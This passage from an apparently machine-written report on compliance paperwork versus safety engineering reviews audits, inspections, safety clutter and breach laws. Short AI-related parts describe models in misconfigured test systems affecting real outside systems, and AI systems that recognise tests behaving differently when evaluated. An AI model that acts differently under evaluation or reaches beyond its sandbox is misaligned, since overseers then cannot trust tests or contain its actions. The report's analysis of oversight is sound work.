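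The leaked reports are potentially much stronger evidence. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 type 2 reports reportedly had the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing. Auditors do reuse standard wording, so matching sentences alone don't show that nobody tested anything. Identical tests would be more damaging, because audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and procedures do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

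DeepDelver says that their own company had no time to rewrite policies its staff knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway. Delve had sold the company SOC 2 for $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. DeepDelver also says that Delve's website for the company listed security measures before anyone there had done any compliance work. If this is true, a careless firm could obtain these documents about as easily as a careful one, so the documents would not help outsiders tell the two apart. It would also mean that the buyer, as well as the seller, was willing to accept a document that misdescribed the buyer's security.

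DeepDelver is anonymous and therefore harder to question than a named writer, and DeepDelver's admission doesn't establish what happened at other clients. Scape, a Delve customer, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. Scape had an obvious reason to say so, but it may well be right.

#### Whether false certificates would explain the breach

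Even an honest certificate would not have guaranteed that LiteLLM was safe from attack. A SOC 2 report covers the controls a supplier has described, and Jeff Brown of IANS says it "was never meant to be a security guarantee". If LiteLLM had not listed pinning its build tools as a control, a diligent auditor might have had no reason to test for it. The auditor might or might not have noticed the long-lived passwords.

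The breach is therefore poor evidence that LiteLLM's certificates were false, and proving them false would not establish that a genuine audit would have prevented the breach. The case does show that a company could advertise two respected certificates while its release process had serious faults, much as Rahaman and colleagues' deliberately flawed shop could pass its scans.

The lawsuits have not settled these questions. Two proposed class actions filed on April 1 named only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Another suit also named Delve and BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Accounts from that spring describe complaints but no ruling on whether Delve's audits were genuine. Mercor said in June that it had finished its own investigation, and it offered the affected contractors credit monitoring.

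### Anthropic's misconfigured test systems

Safety engineering can also fail at an expert developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which cybersecurity tests affected real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test systems connected to the internet.

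Engineering was clearly lacking, since isolation is one of the most basic ways to make such a test safe. An automated check could have tried to reach an outside address before each test and canceled the test if it succeeded. If Anthropic had a written rule that test systems must be isolated, its staff still needed a reliable way to check that they were following it. If it had no such rule, the document was missing as well as the engineering. A checklist that required somebody to run the connection test and record the result would have been useful paperwork. A misconfiguration is not evidence that compliance work had taken up the engineers' time.

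### Why inquiries find so much bad paperwork

These cases show that an organization's practice can differ from its documents in the way Meyer and Rowan described, sometimes with terrible results. They are much less useful for estimating how common this is, or how much bad documents add to the risk of an accident, because investigators rarely examine organizations where nothing went wrong.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 organizations have badly written safety documents. If document quality makes no difference and 1% of organizations have a serious accident in a year, there will be ten accidents, eight of them at organizations with bad documents. If bad documents double the risk to 2%, there will be 18 accidents, 16 of them at such organizations. Investigators would find bad documents after 80% of accidents in the first case and 89% in the second. Three inquiries would all find them about half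 the time in the first case and 70% of the time in the second, so a reader who knew only about those three inquiries could hardly tell whether bad documents raise the risk.

This will probably be a problem for AI. Stelling and colleagues gave developers' safety frameworks low scores, so an inquiry into an accident at any of those developers would find a weak framework, whatever caused the accident.

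Hindsight also makes neglected warnings look clearer than they were. The Baker Panel acknowledged this when it judged BP's chief executive, John Browne. According to MarketWatch, it wrote that "in hindsight" more leadership on process safety would likely have produced better results. The Nimrod safety case contained a long list of hazards, and the people preparing it did not know which one would bring down an aircraft.

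A fairer test is whether somebody could have made the same criticism the day before the accident, and several of the criticisms pass. QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports in 2004 and counted the open hazards. BP's safety staff had warned its managers. A competent security engineer could have objected to LiteLLM's long-lived passwords without knowing that anyone would attack Trivy. The claim that BP should have recognized the full consequences of doing without a flare is more likely to depend on hindsight.

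Safety paperwork that works leaves much less of a record than paperwork that fails. If an engineer writing another aircraft's safety case notices a hot pipe near a fuel tank and has it moved, there is no fire and no inquiry. Missing these successes makes paperwork look worse than it is. But inquiries may also miss many firms that have hollow documents and have been lucky enough to avoid an accident, so they could either overstate or understate how often documents are useless. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the faults their risk assessments found before release and how they responded. Even engineering successes are easy to miss. LiteLLM's customers only learned that pinned versions had protected the Docker image because the company's other way of distributing its software had failed.

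## Interviews and surveys inside organizations

Accident inquiries seldom examine routine paperwork, but staff can describe it. Interviews and surveys of staff are the most direct evidence of why organizations keep documents that nobody uses. They are much weaker evidence of how much those documents reduce safety, because most of the studies below rely on a few dozen volunteers or fewer, and none of the interview studies measured harm.

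### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines "safety work" as whatever an organization does mainly to manage safety, and the "safety of work" as the prevention of injury. Safety work includes engineering as well as paperwork. It may contribute to the safety of work, but Rae and Provan argue that it is mostly a performance. An organization can hardly show the injuries it has prevented, so it offers evidence of its safety work instead.

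Rae and Provan don't conclude that organizations should stop performing safety work. A company that did none couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might then be unable to operate. A hospital's risk register could be worth keeping for this reason even if it never prevented an error.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) describes what safety staff do at work. They concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others and on encouraging people to value it. They found it harder to get physical changes made to the workplace, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. Often they couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. These findings suggest that safety staff lacked authority as much as time. They don't show that the companies neglected engineering, since a safety department could spend most of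 its week on paperwork while other departments make the physical changes.

### How safety clutter builds up

Provan and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for safety work that piles up without making operations safer. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of construction by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarizes three ways earlier research found that it grows. Organizations duplicate an activity, apply a rule to people who don't need it, or specify a simple precaution in too much detail. In a 2020 talk, *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan described companies that required permits for dangerous jobs and then extended them to every job. Workers learned to fill in permits quickly and stopped giving extra thought to the fifth of jobs that were really dangerous.

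Organizations can add a form after every audit, meeting or accident, but they have few occasions to remove one. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that the organizations in the original research didn't ask for evidence before adding an activity. Provan says that anyone who questions a form risks seeming not to care about safety, and that colleagues fear going to jail if they drop it and an accident follows. Whoever removed the form would be blamed for the accident, while each person who used to fill it in would save only a little time.

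Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other construction bodies for *Decluttering Safety*. An employers' representative said that firms knew nobody read their safe work method statements, some of them 60 to 90 pages long, so they added a short card on the same hazards. Outsiders also add to the paperwork. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors within 12 months and kept rewriting its safety system because they disagreed about what it should contain.

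Provan suggests three tests for deciding whether an activity is worth keeping:

1. **Contribution:** What is the activity supposed to do for safety?
2. **Confidence:** How does the organization know that it is doing this?
3. **Consensus:** Do managers, specialists, safety staff and the workers themselves agree that it helps?

The hospital could apply the second test to its risk register by counting the entries that led someone to change the summarizing tool or how doctors used it. Counting completed entries would show only that people were filling in the register.

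At a mine Provan examined, workers filled in a card before each job to identify hazards. The managers said they knew the cards worked because people completed them. Provan and the managers read a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and ticked the boxes as usual.

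The cards clearly failed to get that machine repaired. The other 7,998 cards are harder to interpret, because a worker who noticed a hazard and dealt with it before starting might also have ticked every box. Provan's stories come from a practitioner who runs a safety consultancy, and its likely customers are companies with a lot of safety clutter. Large contractors that would save money from less paperwork helped sponsor Lim and colleagues' research, although a regulator also contributed.

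Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long focus groups with 29 experienced practitioners and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 construction sites. They distinguish "pure" clutter, which has little value in any form, from "conditional" clutter, a useful activity that is badly designed or delivered. A 90-page method statement might be conditional clutter, in which case the firm should shorten it rather than scrap it. They write that a causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and Lim and colleagues say the effects of removing supposed clutter are untested. Some of the forms that interviewees resent may still protect them.

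### Launches and metrics at technology companies

Responsible-AI staff, whose work includes looking for unfairness and other harms in a company's products, mostly blame something other than paperwork. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Most interviewees were current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and four worked on machine learning without that focus.

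Product teams were generally friendly, but the responsible-AI staff usually had no authority to require changes, so they had to persuade the teams. One interviewee, whom the paper calls Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with a product team and offered to help it make a better product. Others looked for the most influential person on a team or made their testing tools as easy to use as possible.

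Teams were hardest to persuade near a launch. They often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would delay its release. One interviewee remembered the typical answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Advice had more effect at the design stage, when the product's direction was still easy to change.

Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and the number of users. An intern whose company depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing people down, but never saw any. When responsible-AI staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of trouble, but here the measurable task was selling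 the product, not documenting it.

Frequent reorganizations made things worse because staff depended on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Objecting could also be personally risky. An interviewee called Dave left a company after realizing he would have to tell teams to cancel launches and would have no protection if they resented it.

Several interviewees wanted more formal procedure, with leaders requiring ethics reviews early in a product's development. Paperwork might have helped them if it had authority behind it. Ali and colleagues published the study in June 2023, a month before New York City began enforcing its hiring-audit law and well before California's SB 53, so it can't show whether the newer rules have given such staff more power or just added to their paperwork.

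The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since contracts may silence people with the worst experiences, while satisfied staff may see little reason to talk. A director at a large company, one of the few interviewees from outside the field, gave a very different account, saying that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

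### Compliance as a way to win a security budget

Security chiefs have faced formal requirements for much longer, and they say compliance uses up part of their budgets but also helps them get larger ones. For *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 current security chiefs and one former chief in the United States between June and September 2023. The interviewees worked in technology, finance, health care and higher education, and typically had to follow four compliance standards.

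One respondent, in a regulated industry, said that senior managers paid for compliance and contractual obligations first, and that getting any further funding to manage risk was an achievement. Another had obtained a payment-card security certificate for a company that held no card numbers, because several customers wanted it for their own audits.

Some security chiefs used compliance rules to get funding for work they already wanted to do. They would "lead with the compliance requirement" when asking for money, because executives couldn't question it. Security chiefs also had more success pointing to gaps identified using a maturity model, which grades an organization's defenses against recommended practice, than presenting their own list of risks. In these cases, compliance and engineering complemented each other. About half of those interviewed thought compliance made security easier or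 matched it closely, and half thought it slowed security down or wasn't enough. Some people may hold both views, since a rule can raise the minimum standard and also waste time.

Citing a rule to get funding probably works only for engineering that the rule plausibly covers. A hospital's security chief could cite health-privacy law when asking for tighter control over who opens patient records. Clinicians who wanted to compare the AI tool's summaries with the original notes every month might have no rule to cite, so a budget that puts compliance first could leave that work unfunded.

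An older study gives compliance a smaller role. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives in health care, finance, retail and government. The executives named perceived risk reduction as the main reason for investing in security, followed by compliance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The single biggest driving factor for cybersecurity investment and 5 other takeaways*. HealthExec reported that IBM's security business sponsored the study. The answers also depend on what executives are willing to say about themselves, and reducing risk is a more flattering reason than obeying a regulator.

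Boards may favor compliance partly because they can understand it. *Beyond the Firewall* (Learmount, 2026), which drew on interviews with 23 leaders in business, policy and security, found that boards often lack security expertise and focus on compliance or financial risk. The chief executive of the cybersecurity company ISTARI wrote the foreword, and such companies benefit when boards worry more about security. However, another interview study, *Inexpert Supervision*, also found that boards without expertise tend to ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?" A certificate is an easy answer to that question, and a director who doesn't understand security may not know what to ask next.

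Ruth and colleagues' interviews also bear on whether firms underinvest at all. The security chiefs did not aim for perfect security, and one thought a company with a top rating was probably spending too much. Another said that most of the weaknesses behind breaches have known technical solutions, which companies put off because of the expense and labor. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, which counts only the firm's own losses, putting off these fixes would sometimes be the best choice.

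### Reports that lawyers would rather not see written

Legal risk can suppress a document that engineers would find useful. After a security breach, investigators can write a report explaining how the attackers got in and how to prevent another breach. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) found that lawyers often advise against writing this report. The study's 69 interviews included 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry.

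In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. If a report on a breach mentions that the company hadn't installed an update, customers can use it to argue that the company was negligent. A list of recommended repairs is also a legal risk, because the company may not make them all before the next breach. Lawyers try to keep reports confidential by hiring the investigators themselves, so that the work counts as part of their legal advice or as preparation for a lawsuit. Court rulings, especially one about a breach at the bank Capital One, have made this protection less reliable.

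Many lawyers now prefer no report. One obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling and in fewer than 25% afterward. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Most of the lawyers wanted recommendations delivered orally or on slides. In one case, investigators argued at length about whether they could write that a server was vulnerable.

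The advice can also affect tests done before any breach. After a penetration test (a simulated attack) had terrible results, one lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. But most of the lawyers made only superficial changes to such work.

Investigators said that written reports help security departments track repairs and get money for them, so a lack of reports could mean less engineering. Most lawyers disagreed that clients were less likely to follow oral recommendations, but a sizable minority agreed. Some participants dismissed investigators' advice as obvious, or as an attempt to sell more services. All the participants had a profession to defend, and Woods and colleagues doubted that they could reliably judge the effect on security. The interviews are good evidence that American lawyers commonly discourage written reports, but they don't show how many repairs go undone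 as a result.

In 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig still advised companies to consider hiring investigators through their lawyers to help keep the findings confidential (republished by Mondaq as *Cyber Incident Response*).

This is a problem for policies that rely on penalties. In Burnat and Davidson's game, a developer escapes punishment when evidence of harm is missing, and these lawyers help their clients avoid creating evidence. Raising the penalty for negligence would give companies another reason not to write things down. Strict liability might weaken that reason, because an injured customer would no longer need the report to prove carelessness, though the report could still help prove what caused the harm.

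Woods and colleagues discuss several remedies. Special confidentiality for security investigations would let investigators write freely but also make it harder for customers to win compensation. Lawmakers could instead require companies to record and share specific evidence, or governments could pay for public investigations like those that follow air crashes. Insurers could start by asking for reports on minor incidents, since few of these end in court.

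### How executives judge security spending

Executives may also underinvest because they misjudge the problem. In *The Behavioral Economics of Why Executives Underinvest in Cybersecurity*, Blau (2017), of the behavioral economics consultancy ideas42, points out that nobody can calculate the return on a security purchase with much confidence, so executives rely on their own judgment. Blau argues that some use the wrong mental models to decide how much to spend and where. For example, Ramzipoor, writing for the software company ServiceNow, reports Blau's view that executives often treat security as something to think about once a year or once a quarter. That habit suits a yearly audit but not the monitoring of an AI tool.

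There is some experimental evidence that experts misjudge security investment. In *Decision Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development*, Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2017) had 67 people play a game in which they invested in a company's defenses over five simulated years. Attacks were unpredictable, and defenses took time to build. Experienced security professionals made systematic errors similar to those of graduate students. The professionals understood the delays no better than the students, and did worse than them when there was less uncertainty.

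The game had no customers asking for certificates and no lawyers discouraging reports, so neither could explain the players' errors. The result supports only part of Blau's argument, because a player who misunderstands delays may invest at the wrong time without investing too little overall. It is also a reason for caution about the interviews. The security chiefs interviewed by Ruth and colleagues attributed unfixed weaknesses to budgets, staff shortages and other departments' priorities. They may well have been right, but people who misjudge a delay in a game probably wouldn't tell an interviewer that they had made the same mistake at work.

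## Field experiments on audits, inspections and fines

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which firms get a new kind of audit, an inspection or a fine, and compare them with the rest. Without random assignment the comparison is misleading, because firms that seek an audit or attract an inspector already differ from other firms. Field experiments also don't depend on people's accounts of their own behavior.

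Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, illustrates the problem with a voluntary program run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. The program recognizes workplaces that manage safety well. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average, but they must have a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the program's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The program will then appear to have reduced its members' injuries. The same problem affects any certificate that requires a good record.

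Injury rates can make inspections look less effective or more effective than they are. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when firms no longer choose and pay their own auditors. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants must file a yearly audit. Under the existing system, each plant hired an auditor to visit three times a year and measure its pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

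The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
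4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. For soot and other airborne particles, the old-system auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

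The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement is unlikely to have come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the estimate. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

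The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. More honest auditing therefore gave a slightly dirty plant little reason to change.

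Plants in both groups in the experiment had to file the same kind of report, and pollution fell when the reports became more accurate. Compliance paperwork can therefore lead to real improvements when its contents are reliable and the regulator acts on them. However, the experiment didn't vary the amount of paperwork or measure what plants spent on pollution control, so it can't show whether audits took money from engineering.

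The experiment also can't show which of the four changes worked, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes might be useless alone. For example, if nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take the higher pay and still invent the readings.

There is limited evidence on the effects of the separate parts. Auditors under the new system reported much more pollution once accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants after a recent repeat visit.

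*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* tentatively estimates benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant. These figures depend on strong assumptions, and the experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might learn to collude with the people checking them.

Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's 2025 national audit rules adopt one part of the package, assigning auditors to projects at random. But Mongabay India notes that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. If plants still pay their auditors directly, the Gujarat results may be a poor guide to how the national system will perform.

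### Randomized inspections

Inspecting plants more often achieved much less in Gujarat than improving the audits. In a related experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet they complied only slightly more, so counting citations would have greatly overstated the benefit of the extra inspections. The extra visits went to plants at random, whereas the regulator normally concentrated on those it expected to pollute most. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

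Random inspections had a clearer benefit in California, where the state's workplace-safety regulator used them in dangerous industries from 1996 to 2006. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. All had a single site, and each pair came from the same industry and region. The inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs.

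The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, but the evidence is stronger for jobs. According to Levine, the 95% confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the inspections could have caused a loss that the study was too small to detect. About 4% of inspected firms and 6% of the others had closed by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

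Some of these firms may have been investing less in safety than was in their own financial interest. Injury claims cost the average firm or its insurer about $25,000 a year, so a 26% reduction saves roughly $6,600. If the precautions cost less than the firm's share of those savings, the firm would have gained by taking them without an inspection. But the study didn't measure the cost of the precautions, and insurers may have kept some of the savings.

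Recorded injuries could also fall because firms record fewer of the injuries that occur. Most earlier studies relied on the injury logs that OSHA requires firms to keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep these logs more carefully, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

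Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims, which pay for medical care and lost wages, instead of the logs. Levine argues that inspections don't change the incentives to record these claims. If firms had mainly hidden minor injuries, the average cost per claim would have risen, but it fell by about 18%. Employers could still have discouraged expensive claims, so underreporting remains possible, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole result.

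A larger study of a federal program found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a lottery that covered 13,251 workplaces. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and 24% of the others received an inspection within the following three years, which would tend to understate the benefit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection in the program reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. This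 agrees with the Gujarat evidence that regulators can gain a lot from choosing which sites to inspect.

### A fine for late parents

A penalty can also make behavior worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes after the four o'clock pickup time. They dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

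| Average late arrivals per center each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so some may have feared that the center would expel their child. They could infer from the fine that $2.70 was the worst they could expect. The other explanation is that parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness, and once there was a price, they felt free to buy extra time.

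The security specialist Lenny Zeltser applies the second explanation to companies in *Could Regulatory Compliance Encourage Weaker Security?* A company that has followed the rules can tell the public after a breach that it did what society expected, so it may feel less obliged to do more. The essay has no data on companies. Guilt may well influence an engineer who knows about a fault, but probably less so a finance department comparing a fine with the cost of a repair.

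The first explanation seems more likely to carry over, because firms can also see from a low maximum fine how little they have to fear. The Haifa fine was about 0.18% of an average Israeli monthly salary. California's maximum of $1 million per violation of SB 53 is about 0.026% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a seventh of what the parents paid for being late, relative to income. A developer may still worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has less reason than the parents to assume that the fine is the worst that can happen.

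Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made parents pick up their children on time, and their day-care experiment doesn't show that fines generally backfire. In Gujarat, where a plant could lose its electricity, the plants that cut their pollution were those most at risk of severe penalties.

### Telling owners about security faults

Security researchers have run several randomized trials to see whether people fix a fault after being told about it. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found 4,754 German websites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without a required privacy setting. They wrote to most of the owners and did not contact a control group. By the end of the study, 56.6% of the owners they contacted had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

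After about five weeks, roughly 30% of owners had fixed the problem if the message mentioned only visitors' privacy, 43% if it said they were breaking the law, and 50% if it also mentioned fines. So legal requirements can help get a technical fault fixed, as the security chiefs in Ruth and colleagues' interviews said. However, the researchers chose an easy fault to fix and acknowledge that fixing it does little for privacy in practice.

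Many owners hadn't known about the problem, which explains some of the neglect. Nearly a fifth of those who answered a survey didn't know that their site used the tracking service, and even the message without a legal warning worked much better than no message. Another German trial, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), involved faults that leaked information from 1,359 operators' websites. Within a month, 48.9% of the operators who received a notice had fixed the fault, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Explaining the danger in more detail didn't help, and sometimes made letters less effective.

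Notices did not clearly help when most of the harm fell on other people. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, studied 2,320 operators whose networks let computers send data under a false address. Attackers use this weakness to flood other people's systems with traffic. The researchers contacted operators by private email, through public mailing lists and through national security teams. Some messages appealed to fairness or pointed out that most operators had already fixed the problem. The researchers found no convincing evidence that any of these approaches worked better than sending nothing.

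An earlier study without a control group estimated that notices raised the rate of repairs by about 50%. In Lone and colleagues' trial, many operators who received no notice also appeared to fix the problem, so that estimate may include repairs that would have happened without a notice.

This fits the externality argument, but the trial doesn't prove that externalities were the cause. Operators who answered a survey blamed a lack of time and expertise, and changing a network's routers is harder than changing a website setting. The missing privacy setting also mainly affected other people, yet many website owners fixed it. A better test would vary who bears the harm while keeping the repair equally difficult.

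### Applying the results to AI

None of these experiments tested an audit of an AI system, and it would be hard to find enough AI developers for a trial. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six developers get a new audit, so even if those three all did better than the others, there would be a one-in-20 chance of that happening by luck. There are many more deployers. New York City, for example, could assign auditors to employers at random, pay the auditors from a common fund and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the results.

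Such a trial might still miss employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them. In Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in the new system filed no audit each year, about the same share as under the old system.

The Gujarat system also relied on repeatable measurements. A second team could sample the same pipe a few days later and compare the two numbers. A hospital could similarly have a second clinician check its summarizing tool's output against the notes, then pay outside reviewers according to how many serious errors they had missed. This would work much less well for a tool that gradually makes doctors less careful, because the harm might take years to appear and have several possible causes. It would not work for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is nothing to measure again.

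AI systems that recognize tests could also behave differently during them, just as plants in Gujarat, which knew when their auditor was coming, could have reduced pollution for the day. This is one reason to make repeat visits unannounced. For AI, the closest equivalent is to examine a random sample of real use, but the records usually belong to the developer or deployer. The assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to see some of these records, but they are there at the companies' invitation. A regulator that wanted to copy the Gujarat approach would have to choose the assessors itself.

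When harms are too rare to sample, a regulator could test the auditors instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires an auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could plant known faults in a copy of an AI system and pay auditors according to how many they find. This would expose auditors who don't look, but an auditor who finds every planted fault could still miss one that nobody thought to plant.

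## Statistical studies of rule changes

Governments seldom assign rules at random, but they often introduce them in some places before others. Researchers can then compare how outcomes change in places with a new rule and in places without it over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If identity theft rises by 4% in states with a new law and by 10% in the rest, the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of about 6%.

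### Breach notices and identity theft

A breach-notification law requires a firm to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and 45 states had such a law by the end of 2009. A firm writes the notice only after its security has failed, which is unusual for a compliance document. Legislators hoped that firms would spend more on security to avoid sending notices, and that people who received them would protect themselves.

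Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a disclosure law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

The estimate changed considerably as the study progressed. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Please read more carefully* (2008), the first draft found no statistically significant effect, which a trade newspaper misreported as proof that the laws don't work. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* put the early estimate at 2%. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues used data up to 2009 and estimated a 5.7% reduction (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). When they analyzed thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total thefts, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant.

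The regressions in the later draft count all reported identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and mail. If breaches cause at most 35% of identity theft, the upper figure the published study cites, a 6.1% fall in the total would require breach-related theft to fall by at least 17%. That is a large effect for a notification letter, which raises the suspicion that the estimate includes something besides the laws, especially since stricter laws had no larger effect than lenient ones.

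Other problems would make the laws look less effective than they are. A law may prompt more victims to report a theft, although the result held after an adjustment for newspaper coverage of the subject. A national retailer must notify customers in every state that has a law, so any improvement in its security also protects customers in states without one.

The study can't show whether firms did more engineering, because Romanosky and colleagues had no data on security spending. They couldn't use the number of breaches either, since firms began disclosing breaches because of the laws. In the draft, they found some evidence that the benefit appeared about a year after adoption and then faded. They suggest that consumers could have become more cautious for a time. But most consumers did very little. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected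 accepted free credit monitoring. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still described the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

### The exemption for encrypted data

Many breach-notification laws excuse a firm from sending notices if the lost data were encrypted, and so unreadable without a key. The exemption rewards safety engineering, so it might seem a good way to avoid empty paperwork.

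*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) followed 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. The share of hospitals using encryption software rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it in states whose law had a blanket exemption, but only from 50% to 54% in states whose law did not. This difference suggests that the exemption encouraged hospitals to adopt encryption.

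Hospitals that adopted encryption software didn't have fewer data losses. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had a data loss that became public. Hospitals with encryption software were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one, after adjustment for their size, finances and other software. Hospitals with more valuable data might both buy encryption and attract more thieves, so Miller and Tucker also used the exemptions to isolate adoption that the law had encouraged. The estimated increase was then 1.5 points.

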